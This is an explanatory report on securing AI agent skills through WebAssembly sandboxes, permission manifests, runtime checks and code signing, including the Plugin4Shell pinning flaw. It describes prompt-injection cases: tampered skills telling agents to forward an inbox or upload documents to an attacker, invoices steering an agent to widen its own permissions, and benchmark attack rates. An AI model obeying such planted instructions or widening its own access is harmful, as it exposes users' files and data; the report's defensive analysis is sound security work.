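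3. The program gets its own block of memory. Its addresses count from the start of that block, and the runtime stops any access past the end.
4. The runtime translates the program into machine code and keeps that code outside the block. Every call in it leads to one of the program's own functions or to an import.

Suppose a malicious invoice exploits a bug in a PDF library compiled from C to WebAssembly. The attacker can still overwrite the library's data and perhaps make it call the wrong function, but can't add new code, because the machine code lies outside the memory that the library can write to. If the program doesn't import a function that reaches the network, the attacker can't open a connection.

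Most programs need some outside functions. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of them, covering files, clocks, random numbers and network connections. A host can supply some without the others. For files, the host opens particular folders in advance and passes the program a handle to each. The program can name files only relative to those folders. A program that imports the file functions but receives no folder can't open any files with them.

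Wassette adds a separate policy for each component, and each policy grants nothing at first. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* describes grants for files and folders, network hosts, and environment variables. When the agent calls a tool, Wassette looks up the component's policy, prepares the WASI functions with only those grants, and starts the component. If the bookkeeper also installs an exchange-rate component and lets it contact one website, the invoice parser gains no new access, whereas in Claude Code's shared sandbox it could contact that website too.

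### An invoice parser without imports

Developers describe a component's functions in a language called WebAssembly Interface Types (WIT). An interface for the invoice parser could look like this:

```
package bookkeeper:invoices;

world invoice-parser {
    record invoice-row {
        supplier: string,
        invoice-date: string,
        invoice-number: string,
        total-cents: s64,
    }

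    enum parse-error {
        not-a-pdf,
        no-readable-text,
        missing-field,
    }

    export parse-invoice:
        func(pdf: list<u8>) -> result<invoice-row, parse-error>;
}
```

The `export` line defines the one function the parser offers. The function takes the PDF as a list of bytes and returns either a row or one of three errors. The harness reads the file beforehand and writes the row to `totals.xlsx` afterwards.

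The return type limits the harm too. A hijacked parser can return a false total, but it can't return a second row or choose where the harness saves the first. It can't use an error to send the model a message, because errors come from a fixed list. The supplier's name and invoice number are still free text, so the harness should write them to the spreadsheet without showing them to the model.

The interface has no `import` lines. A tool that contacts websites might have one for `wasi:http/outgoing-handler`, WASI's function for sending web requests. But a reviewer can't rely on the interface file alone. Microsoft's documentation includes a JavaScript weather tool whose interface file lists only the exported function, even though its code sends web requests. Packaging software can add imports that the author didn't write in the file. Python components, for example, often import clocks and random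 numbers because the Python interpreter uses them. The reviewer should therefore list the compiled component's imports with a free tool such as wasm-tools.

Wassette is an awkward host for this interface because it converts tool-call arguments from JSON, a text format. The model would have to write out the PDF as a list of numbers, about 100,000 of them for a 100 KB invoice. A harness could avoid this by including Wasmtime and passing the bytes directly, because components contain nothing specific to MCP. With Wassette, a more practical design would have the parser take a file name and import the file functions, with permission to read the `invoices` folder. A hijacked parser could then read every invoice in the folder, but it still couldn't change them or contact anyone.

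### Absent access and denied access

A Python script in Claude Code's sandbox can attempt any system call, and whether the attempt fails depends on the sandbox profile and the software that enforces it. The empty-allowlist bug in Anthropic's early sandbox package couldn't affect a component without network functions, because the component has no network access for an allowlist to restrict.

Wassette uses both kinds of limit. A component that imports the web-request function can call it, and Wassette then checks the host name against the component's policy. In Microsoft's demonstration, a component that fetches web pages needed permission for opensource.microsoft.com before it could read a post there. A mistake in the policy or in the check could let such a component contact the wrong host.

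| | Python script in Claude Code's sandbox | Component with a web-request import and no granted hosts | Component with no network import |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hostile code can attempt | Any system call | A web request through Wassette | No network operation |
| What prevents the connection | The kernel and the proxy | Wassette's policy check | The function is absent |
| Could a wrong setting open the network? | Yes | Yes | No |

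The setup in the last column is also easier to audit. To find out whether the Python script can reach the network, a reviewer has to understand the sandbox profile, the proxy and any exceptions that the user approved. For the component, the reviewer only has to read a short list of imports, provided that the runtime works correctly.

### What the guarantee depends on

Wasmtime translates untrusted code into machine code that runs inside Wassette's process, so a bug in the translation could let a component reach memory outside its block. Wassette's *Changelog* lists a November 2025 fix for a Wasmtime vulnerability in the code that connects hosts and components. The same release fixed a flaw in a library for unpacking archives, which is part of Wassette's own software and runs outside any sandbox. Version 0.4.0 includes Wasmtime 38.0.4. A user who installed it in June 2026 got a runtime that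 was months old and lacked any fixes published since. An operating-system sandbox around Wassette would give an attacker a second boundary to break.

The functions the host supplies matter just as much, since each one is a broker. A function that ran any command it was given would make the parser's separate memory almost useless.

The weakest part of Wassette may be how it grants permissions. Microsoft recommends that users request them by asking the agent in ordinary language. The agent then calls one of Wassette's built-in tools, such as `grant-network-permission`. The model that reads the invoices can also call these tools, so an instruction in an invoice could lead it to widen a component's access. Depending on its settings, the agent product may ask the user to confirm, but users approve most prompts. Microsoft also says that agents sometimes get stuck on a permission error, and suggests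 adding "please fix the permission errors" to the request, which tells the model to grant whatever access the component requested.

Wassette's `--disable-builtin-tools` option removes the grant tools from the agent. The bookkeeper or an IT department can instead set permissions from the command line before the session. This seems clearly better for a parser whose needs never change.

Users can still grant a Wassette component too much access by accident, although Microsoft's *MCP Threat Model* claims that the design makes it "impossible to accidentally grant excessive permissions". Microsoft's own permissions guide includes an example, labelled as too permissive, that gives a component read and write access to the whole file system, and nothing in Wassette prevents a user from copying it. The threat model's other claim is better supported. It says that a component cannot raise its own privileges,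 so malicious code in it stays within the policy.

Wassette also doesn't restrict the agent's other tools. Before its web-fetching demonstration, Microsoft tells users to turn off Copilot's built-in fetch tool so that Copilot will use the confined one. The bookkeeper would also have to turn off the shell and file tools, or the model could use them instead of the component. Developers can sign components cryptographically, but a signature doesn't limit what a component does.

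### Speed and porting

Microsoft says components run processor-heavy work at close to native speed, but gives no measurements. In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda, Powers and colleagues compared native programs from a standard benchmark suite with WebAssembly versions running in browsers. On average, the WebAssembly versions were 45 percent slower in Firefox and 55 percent slower in Chrome. Browsers have changed since, and Wasmtime uses a different compiler, so these figures are only a rough guide. If reading a month's invoices takes 20 seconds natively, a 50 percent slowdown would add 10 seconds, which the bookkeeper would probably accept.

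Porting is a much bigger drawback, because developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers as components. Microsoft calls this difficulty "the biggest barrier to adoption". For Python, it advises developers to use the standard library, pure-Python packages, and modules already tested with componentize-py, which turns Python code into a component.

Many Python packages contain C code, which their developers distribute as machine code for particular processors. A WebAssembly runtime can't load that machine code, so somebody has to compile the C code to WebAssembly and combine it with a Python interpreter built the same way. Pyodide's developers have done this for many packages, but according to the most recent guidance Willison could find, from October 2024, Pyodide runs only in a browser or in Node.js, a JavaScript runtime. Its ports therefore won't work in Wasmtime without changes.

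WASI also has no function for starting another program. This makes a hijacked parser safer, but it rules out many of the methods that document skills use:

| Software | In a WebAssembly component |
|---|---|
| pypdf, openpyxl | Written in Python, so good candidates |
| pdfplumber | Needs ports of the C and C++ code in the image and PDF libraries it depends on |
| pandas | Needs ports of its own compiled code and of NumPy's |
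| pdftoppm, Tesseract | The component can't start them, so a developer would have to build them in as libraries |
| LibreOffice | The component can't start it, and porting it means porting an office suite |

The invoice skill could work with pypdf if the invoices contain digital text. Scans would require more engineering, or a broker that runs Tesseract in a separate sandbox. A Linux sandbox or a virtual machine suits Anthropic's Office skills better.

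Wassette's changelog also lists memory limits for individual components, which would contain a PDF like the one that exploited pypdf.

### Firefox's isolated libraries

A developer can get some of this protection without porting a whole application. Firefox already ran web pages in sandboxed processes, but a bug in one font or image library could still give an attacker access to everything in that process, including the page's data. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with RLBox, a framework that puts individual C and C++ libraries in their own sandboxes inside the process.

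Firefox still used the sandboxed library's results, so isolation alone wasn't enough. If a hijacked image library returned a false size, Firefox might write past the end of its own memory. RLBox therefore marks every value from a sandboxed library as tainted. The C++ compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value before checking it, so a programmer can't forget the check. The invoice harness needs similar checks, such as whether a date is real and a total is within a plausible range.

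The researchers tested RLBox on libraries that decode images, video and audio, and on zlib, a decompression library. They reported modest slowdowns and only a minor effect on page load times. Zlib is especially relevant here because PDF and Word files usually contain compressed data.

Mozilla first used RLBox with WebAssembly for Graphite, a library that lays out text in certain fonts. In Firefox 95, released in December 2021, Mozilla isolated five libraries this way, including the spelling checker Hunspell and the XML parser Expat. It compiled each library to WebAssembly and then translated that into machine code that kept WebAssembly's restrictions, so Firefox didn't need to start a separate runtime for the libraries.

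This is good evidence that WebAssembly can contain individual parsers in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence for agent skills, because Mozilla chose the libraries one at a time and had engineers who could adapt the code around them, which few skill authors could do. But the maintainers of a popular PDF library could isolate the library once for everyone. A skill's script could then call the isolated library while the rest of the script stayed in an operating-system sandbox.

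### Code that the model has just written

Some skills have no fixed script to port, because the model writes new code for each document. Two small projects run this code in WebAssembly.

Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, describes a Python package for running sandboxed code, which he built largely with coding agents. It uses MicroPython, a small version of Python for devices with little memory. The interpreter takes up 362 KB when compiled to WebAssembly and includes 78 lines of C that let sandboxed code call functions the host chooses to offer. Because the C code runs inside the sandbox, Willison expects that a serious mistake in it would at worst stop the program with an error.

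Willison's package limits memory and uses Wasmtime's fuel, a budget that falls as the program executes instructions. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime stops the program. Willison set the default to 20 million units but isn't confident this is the right value.

Willison labelled the package an alpha release and doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. He asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it hadn't succeeded by the time he wrote. One model's failure is weak evidence of security, and he hopes that companies with professional security teams will build their own versions. MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library, so the invoice skill's usual PDF libraries probably wouldn't run in it.

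Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, built a prototype agent that has no shell and can execute only WebAssembly. The model writes a program in Rust, one tool compiles it, and another runs it in Wasmtime with access to a list of folders but no network sockets. In one test, the model wrote a program that sorted the lines of a text file, ran it with access to a single folder, and read the result back. Compiling a program that prints ten prime numbers takes only seconds, but the compiled program is about 1.75 MB.

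Each run logs the folders the program could use, so a reviewer can see the limits of what the run might have changed. Those limits are very hard to work out from a shell command. But the model chooses the folders. Monperrus suggests that a supervisor could reject any folder outside the task's workspace. Without such a check, the log would record excessive access without preventing it.

Monperrus states only one caveat, that his method works smoothly only for small Rust packages with no dependencies. He lists no security limits, and two of his claims go too far. He writes that prompt injection can at worst get code to run inside the sandbox, but the model also has tools for writing and editing files, which run outside it. He also says that a program that runs out of fuel leaves nothing half done. But if it runs out after updating one file and before updating the next, the first change stays.

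Mini Me, an agent for very small models, uses the same approach for tools that people write in advance. k33g (2026) explains in *One day, one feature* that Mini Me's WebAssembly tools get no network access, no environment variables, and only the folders the user opens. This lets the user add tools without giving the agent a shell. k33g restricts the tools because small models sometimes invent far-fetched parameters, so the limits help even when nobody is attacking.

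## Permission manifests for skills

Wassette gives a component no access until somebody writes a policy for it, and Claude Code's sandbox fits a particular skill only if somebody writes a profile for it. The skill's author usually knows best what its scripts need and could list those needs in a manifest. In the skill standard, only the `allowed-tools` field looks like a place for them.

### A field that removes prompts

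The field pre-approves tools but doesn't restrict the skill. If the invoice skill's author lists `Read` and `Bash`, Claude Code lets the agent use both without asking the bookkeeper, but only during the turn that invokes the skill.

Leaving a needed tool off the list may show the bookkeeper an extra prompt, but listing a tool that the skill doesn't need removes a prompt that might have stopped an attack. Pandey and colleagues point out that the pre-approval also travels with the skill into every code repository where someone installs it.

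The field has no term for credentials or environment variables, which an attacker would most want to steal. Contributors have made four separate proposals in the standard's repository for fields that would cover this kind of access.

### What published skills can do

Pandey and colleagues compared such declarations with what the 6,309 skills in their scan appeared able to do. First, a Claude model read every file in each skill and listed the kinds of access the contents supported. Then an agent ran all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox, which recorded their processes, tool calls and network activity. A Google model assessed the record for most skills. The researchers didn't limit these runs to suspicious skills, so the results also cover harmless ones.

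Half of the skills showed evidence of running shell commands. Evidence of reading files appeared in 35 percent, writing files in 31 percent, using the network in 31 percent, and using credentials in 13 percent. A skill that can run shell commands can usually do all of these things, so the lower figures understate what skills could do. The study found 397 skills that combined credentials with network access, which is enough to steal a key.

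Only 5.4 percent of the skills received a malicious or suspicious verdict. Of the 1,621 skills with the most serious exposure, 1,306 looked benign. A marketplace that scans only for malice would therefore miss most of the skills that could do serious damage if someone hijacked them.

Few authors declare the access their skills have. Of the lists that authors did provide, 59 percent understated the skill's access, 39 percent overstated it, and some did both. Only 22 percent matched. Authors tended to leave out shell and network access and to list file reading that the skill didn't seem to need.

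The two marketplaces differed sharply:

| | ClawHub | SkillsMP |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that declare any tools | 17.7% | 9.9% |
| Declarations that understate the skill's access | 88% | 31% |

The study doesn't explain this gap. ClawHub's skills may do more, which would give their authors more to omit. Either way, getting more authors to fill in the field wouldn't by itself make the declarations reliable.

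All of these figures are estimates from a scanner owned by Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work. No outside party has evaluated the scanner. The sandbox runs can't confirm much, because each run uses only a few of a skill's functions. They recorded shell use in about 8 percent of skills, although half seemed capable of it.

Pandey and colleagues left the most popular skills and the unused ones out of their sample, and a single publisher supplied 266 of the skills they kept. But the estimates would have to be very wrong to change the main result, since seven in ten skills appeared to have at least one significant kind of access and only about one in eight declared anything.

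### SkillGuard's manifest and run-time check

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, propose a manifest that does restrict a skill. It is a JSON file in which each entry names a kind of access, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`, and gives it one of three effects:

- **allow**: the action goes ahead
- **confirm**: the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or refuse
- **deny**: SkillGuard blocks the action

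An entry can also include constraints, such as limiting file access to the project folder or blocking commands that match a pattern. These constraints still apply after a user grants approval for the whole session.

SkillGuard works through hooks, which many agents already offer, so developers don't have to change the agent itself. One of the test cases is a Word skill to which an attacker has added an instruction to back up the finished document. The backup script actually uploads it to the attacker's server. SkillGuard handles it like this:

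1. When the session starts, SkillGuard loads the default rules for the project.
2. When the agent loads the Word skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in the skill's manifest.
3. The agent follows the added instruction and asks to run the backup script.
4. The hook intercepts the command. The command text doesn't show what the script does, so a small agent with read-only access examines the script and infers what it needs.
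5. The small agent finds that the script sends data to the web. The manifest doesn't include `POST_WEB`, so SkillGuard blocks the command.

If the small agent's analysis fails, SkillGuard also blocks the command. The paper is less clear about access that the manifest doesn't mention. SkillGuard asks the user in one passage but blocks the action in the account of the experiments.

Reading the script is better than matching the text of a command, but SkillGuard's check still happens before the program starts. If a malicious invoice then exploits the PDF library used by a benign script, only a sandbox around the running script can restrict the attacker's code to the permissions in the manifest.

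The small agent is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written. Pan and colleagues don't report separately how often this agent infers the right permissions. SkillGuard seems to check each action against one permission list for the whole session. If so, an invoice skill could use permissions that belong to an email skill loaded in the same session.

### Why many attacks still succeed

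Pan and colleagues checked whether SkillGuard's categories cover what skills do by reading 1,260 published skills. They found 784 that explicitly told the agent to act on some resource, with 1,408 mentions of such resources. All but one of the mentions fitted the categories (99.93 percent). This shows that the categories are broad enough, but not that they are narrow enough for least privilege, because `READ_FILE` covers both an invoice and a payroll file unless the author adds a constraint.

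The attack tests used 50 cases from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with tampered copies. The harmful instruction stands out in the "obvious" copies and looks like a normal part of the work in the "contextual" ones. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without SkillGuard, then with it.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
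|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard helped in every case, but contextual attacks still succeeded more than half as often as they did without it. Codex completed 32 legitimate tasks with SkillGuard instead of 40, a drop of one in five that Pan and colleagues call slight. They suggest that some manifests lacked permissions the tasks required. The agents used 24.7 percent more tokens on average with SkillGuard. Codex took nearly twice as long, while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop after SkillGuard blocked something.

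All three models are small, so larger models might give different results. The researchers also measured the legitimate tasks in runs that contained contextual attacks, so the figures are a poor guide to how much these tasks would suffer in everyday use.

The attacks that got through mostly used permissions the skill legitimately had. In one case, a tampered email skill contained an instruction to forward every email in the inbox to an outside address. The manifest permitted this because an email skill has to be able to send email. In another, the instruction was to replace politically sensitive words in a Word document, which takes the same read and write access as any other edit.

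Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to particular domains or addresses. That would stop a skill from contacting an unknown server, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the forwarding, because the forwarded messages would have left through the same email service as legitimate ones. A rule to prevent the forwarding would have to restrict who can receive messages.

SkillGuard's protection is hard to judge from its tests because the researchers approved every request that a manifest declared. They argue that real users would refuse some of these requests, which would make the protection better than the figures suggest. That seems optimistic, given how readily Claude Code's users approve prompts.

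The researchers also wrote the manifests themselves, based on the safe copies of the skills. The simulated attacker could therefore change the skill but not its manifest. A malicious author controls both and can declare `POST_WEB`. Even then, the user can question the declared permission. Cato's modified GIF Creator, for example, would have had to request network access.

### Judging access against the task

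A fixed manifest is a poor fit for actions that are right for one request and wrong for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a published skill that records periods of focused work and graphs them. When a user asks to see the last seven days, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with network settings and traces of the user's command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it, but a manifest that permits Telegram permits it whether or not the user asked.

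SkillScope therefore judges each sensitive action *a* against a particular request *p*:

```
excessive(a, p) = not authorized(a, p)  or  unnecessary(a, p)
```

An action is unnecessary if the agent can still do what the user asked without it. To find such actions, SkillScope maps the skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of connected actions and flags those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. A model then writes requests that would lead the agent to take each flagged action. SkillScope runs each request twice, once normally and once without the action. A model compares the runs and judges whether the request authorized the action.

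SkillScope found 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions in a set of 200 that the researchers had labelled by hand, and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It then found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or 9.6 percent. This is far below the seven in ten from Pandey and colleagues because SkillScope counts a skill only if it does more than at least one request needs, regardless of how much access it has.

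SkillScope also rewrites the skills it flags. It adds conditions to SKILL.md, such as sending a report only if the user asks, and splits scripts so that the agent can run the harmless part alone. In tests, these changes reduced excessive actions from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. With the actions deleted instead, the agent completed only 144. The tests seem to reuse the requests from which SkillScope derived its conditions, so results on new requests could be worse.

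Wu and colleagues call this least-privilege enforcement, but the conditions are instructions that the agent's model has to follow. The rewritten skill runs with the same access as before. In some of the failures, the model missed a condition amid other complex text. An instruction hidden in an invoice could also cause the model to ignore a condition.

SkillScope is more useful for finding excess access in advance. The analysis and rewriting take about 47,000 tokens per skill, and a marketplace would need to run them only once per version. The skill's author could then remove the excess from the manifest. For attacks that exploit bugs in a skill's libraries, Wu and colleagues recommend other defences, such as sandboxing and egress filtering.

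### A confinement theorem without a sandbox

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) models manifests mathematically. It defines a capability as a pair (*r*, *ℓ*), where *r* is a type of resource, such as the file system, and *ℓ* is one of four levels of access: none, read, write or admin. Each skill declares a set of capabilities. The sandbox permits an action that needs (*r*, *ℓ*) only if the skill has declared the same resource at level *ℓ* or higher. A skill that calls another can pass on only capabilities it has itself.

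Bhardwaj's run-time theorem states that no action of a sandboxed skill can exceed what the skill declared. It assumes that the skill has no ambient authority, that nobody can forge a capability, and that the sandbox checks every action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions, but building a sandbox that satisfies them is difficult. Bhardwaj calls the result a "design theorem" and leaves run-time enforcement to future work, so nobody has tested it.

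SkillFortify analyses skills without running them. If it finds no violation, a theorem guarantees that the skill's code stays within its declaration, but only as far as the analyser models the code's behaviour. A skill that downloads its harmful code later can evade this analysis.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 artificially generated skills. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the 270 benign ones. The test measures how well SkillFortify detects known attack patterns, not whether a sandbox would confine a skill. The benign skills were also easy cases. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real benign skills, which often start programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

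The declarations are also too coarse for the invoice skill. Permission to read the file system covers the payroll files as well as the invoices, so even a sandbox that met every assumption would let the skill read both. A WebAssembly component with a handle to a single folder comes closer to what the bookkeeper needs.

Even without a sandbox, Bhardwaj's installer could help by comparing the capabilities that each version of a skill declares with the user's policy and rejecting any version that exceeds it. If an update to the invoice skill added network access to its declared capabilities, it would fail to install. This works only if the declaration is accurate and signing or pinning ties it to the exact code the user installs.

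### A manifest for the invoice skill

A harness could accept a manifest like this one, written in an invented format:

```
skill: invoice-totals
version: 1.0.0

start: python3 extract.py     # run directly, without a shell
read: one folder of PDFs      # the user picks it
write: one .xlsx file         # the user picks it
network: none
other-programs: none
environment: none
memory: 512 MB
time: 2 minutes
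returns: one whole number     # invoices processed

use-when: the user asks for invoice totals
content: copy each supplier, date, number and total as printed
```

The skill's author can't know where the bookkeeper keeps invoices, so the manifest specifies a kind of file instead of a path. The bookkeeper supplies the path by choosing a file. The harness then turns the manifest into a sandbox profile for this one script, so neither the bookkeeper nor an IT department has to write one.

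| Lines | What can enforce them |
|---|---|
| `read`, `write` | The operating system, by showing the script only the chosen folder and file, its own code and the PDF library |
| `network`, `other-programs` | The operating system, by refusing connections and, once Python is running, refusing to start anything else |
| `memory`, `time` | The operating system, by stopping a script that exceeds them |
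| `start`, `environment` | The harness, by launching only this script and passing it no environment variables |
| `returns` | The harness, by rejecting any answer that isn't a whole number |
| `use-when`, `content` | A person or a model, by judging what the request and the invoice mean |

A program can't check the last two lines with a fixed rule. If the bookkeeper types "sort out March", somebody has to decide whether that includes totals. A hijacked parser could also return a believable total that doesn't match the invoice. To catch this, a person or a second model would have to compare the spreadsheet with the PDF.

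If the model runs the skill at the wrong moment, the other lines in the manifest still limit the script to reading the chosen invoices and writing to the chosen spreadsheet. Skill authors should therefore express as much as they can in lines that a program can enforce.

Simple checks can enforce some rules about meaning. An email skill's manifest could restrict recipients to addresses the user typed. The harness could compare the addresses without interpreting the message, and this would have stopped the mass forwarding in SkillGuard's tests. No comparable rule would have caught the replaced words in the Word document.

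### Work for authors and prompts for users

The invoice manifest is about a dozen lines long. Broader skills need more work. In the SkillGuard study, two researchers independently wrote a manifest for each skill, sometimes running the skill first, and then resolved their disagreements. The study reports 171 entries in total and an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 skills. There were 50 test cases, so several may have shared a skill.

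A model could draft the manifest from the skill's files, much as Pandey and colleagues' scanner infers access, and the skill's author could correct the draft. Basing the manifest on a few recorded trial runs would be less reliable, because such runs miss most of what a skill can do. The manifest would then block legitimate work the first time a user needed a rarer function.

If a harness enforces manifests, skill authors will probably declare too much access, as developers of browser extensions did. Marketplaces could counter this by checking each requested permission against the skill's code. Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces or independent assessors publish a profile of what each skill can do, but nobody has tested whether these profiles help users make better decisions.

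Users who are asked to approve permissions too often may stop reading the prompts. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to security warnings, and they doubt that repeated warnings at installation would be enough on their own. SkillGuard could produce many prompts because it asks about permissions it classes as dangerous. About 53 percent of the permissions that Pan and colleagues rated in published skills are in that class. A bookkeeper who sees several prompts for each batch of invoices will probably start choosing "Allow this session" without reading them.

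The invoice manifest needs no such prompts. The bookkeeper has to choose the invoices and the spreadsheet anyway, and choosing them grants the skill access. The harness can refuse everything else without asking, because a skill this narrow has no good reason to request more during a run.

Anthropic's `docx` skill would benefit less because Claude writes a new script for each document, so the skill's author can't name one program in the `start` line. The skill also has to run LibreOffice and pandoc. The manifest could still limit the skill to the chosen document and an output file, and block network access. Those limits would protect the user's other files from a script nobody has reviewed.

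## Plugin4Shell: what signing and pinning can enforce

A manifest describes one version of a skill, but the code can change after the bookkeeper approves the skill. Marketplaces for agent plugins guard against this by pinning, which means recording the exact version an agent should install. In September 2026, Air Security (AIR), the company behind the June skill with the changeable documentation page, disclosed that four coding agents never checked whether they had received the pinned version, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell.

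### The missing check

A plugin can bundle skills with other extensions. Agents often download plugins with Git, which keeps every saved version of a project. Each saved version, called a commit, has a 40-character identifier computed from its contents. A marketplace can review one commit and pin the plugin to it by putting that identifier in its catalogue. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation describes a plugin pinned this way as immune to later changes in its repository.

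AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents asked Git for the pinned commit and then used whatever files came back. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make that request return different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation. To fix this, the agent checks which commit it has after the download and stops if the identifier differs from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, says this takes one line of code.

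AIR calls the attack zero-click because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer version, the agent downloads the plugin again and may receive the attacker's code without the user doing anything.

The attacker still has to control the repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and changing it later or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR, which sells protection for agent extensions, says its earlier research found that outsiders had taken over the repositories of 925 skills in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

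The risk also depends on where the plugin's code is stored. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform blocks the misleading labels the attack depends on. AIR accepts this but points out that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts, some of which allow such labels. Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw, which GitHub's rule doesn't prevent. For the other three agents, exposure depended on how many installed plugins came from outside GitHub, and the number of agents exposed may be far below the "millions" in AIR's headline.

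AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

Digital Matters found that the notes for Claude Code's release don't mention the fix, so companies that rely on release notes to decide when to update had no reason to hurry. Google directs Gemini CLI's users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) says that Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system this attack exploits. Its users therefore avoid the bug but also lack the assurance that a working pin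 would give them.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A pin relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If someone changes one digit in the invoice script, the hash changes completely. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

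Git's 40-character identifiers come from SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers have built pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest author might prepare a harmless and a harmful version that share a hash. Git checks for known collision attacks, but a new skill format should use SHA-256. Plugin4Shell didn't rely on a collision, because the agents never compared the hashes.

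Checking a hash is useful only if the bookkeeper has a trustworthy copy of the correct hash. A digital signature solves part of this problem. The skill's author creates a linked pair of keys, publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. The author's software signs the hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it doesn't show that the signer is honest or that the code is safe.

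Signatures can also authenticate updates, which a plain hash can't. If the invoice skill changes, its old hash no longer matches, whoever made the change. With a signature, the harness can check whether the new version comes from the holder of the same key. That would protect against many repository takeovers, provided the key isn't stored in the repository's own build system, where the new owner could use it.

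A transparency log makes stolen keys easier to discover. It is a public list of signed releases that its operator can only add to. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. In a log with a million entries, the operator can prove that a release is in the log with about 20 hashes. Anyone who kept an earlier final hash can also check that the operator hasn't altered or removed old entries.

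If the harness accepts only releases in the log, a thief who signs a malicious version has to publish it where the real author can see it, and can't quietly send a special version to one victim. But the log only helps if somebody watches it, and the malicious version may run on many computers before anyone objects.

### What a valid signature can't stop

Suppose the invoice skill has a valid signature and every file matches its hash, but a supplier's PDF exploits the PDF library. The attacker's code doesn't change the skill's files, so every check still passes.

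When that code tries to contact the attacker's server, an operating system or a WebAssembly runtime can block the connection because it controls the running program. A signature can only show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

The sandbox depends on the signature too. If an attacker can change `network: none` in the manifest to a list of their own servers, even a sandbox that works correctly will allow those connections. Signing the manifest prevents that change, so the sandbox enforces the author's original setting.

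### A full chain for the invoice skill

No part of the skill standard requires signatures, but a harness and a marketplace could combine these methods as follows:

1. The author's packaging tool hashes every file in the skill's folder, including SKILL.md, the script, the manifest, and a lock file. The lock file lists each library the script uses, with its exact version and hash.
2. The tool puts the file names and hashes in one list, and the author signs the list.
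3. At installation, the harness checks the signature and every hash. It also rejects any file that isn't on the list.
4. The bookkeeper or an IT department approves the manifest. The harness records this approval as a grant tied to the hash of the signed list.
5. Before each run, the harness copies the skill to a folder that only the harness can change, hashes the copies, and uses those copies for the run.
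6. The harness builds the sandbox profile from the signed manifest and starts the script inside it.
7. If any hash differs, the grant is void and the script doesn't start until someone approves the new version.

In compact form, with *H* as the hash function:

```
package = H(list of every file's name and H(file))
grant   = (author's public key, package, expiry date)

start only if H(list of the copies about to run) = package
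```

Signing the code and manifest together stops an attacker from pairing current code with an older manifest that grants more permissions. Rejecting unlisted files matters because Python looks for libraries in the script's own folder first. An added file with the PDF library's name could load in its place without changing any listed file.

Plugin4Shell's victims lacked the fifth step, which goes further than the vendors' repair. Checking the download once doesn't protect the folder afterwards, and another skill might write to it. Even a check just before the run leaves a brief gap when the files could change, if the harness then starts the script from the original folder.

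The harness should also give the model the verified copy of SKILL.md, because if the model prints the file from the original folder through a shell, it may read text that the harness never checked. The harness must keep the grants where the agent's file tools can't edit them. Otherwise, an instruction in an invoice could lead the agent to approve a changed skill.

### Instructions outside the package

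The `brand-landingpage` skill that AIR published in June would pass every hash check in this chain. Its stated purpose was to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Its instructions sent the agent to a website that looked like part of Stitch but belonged to AIR.

*Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, a German blog post, describes how AIR spread the skill. AIR submitted it to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, which are user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. At first, the skill's link led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page could have told agents to download and run a script, but AIR used it only to collect the users' email addresses.

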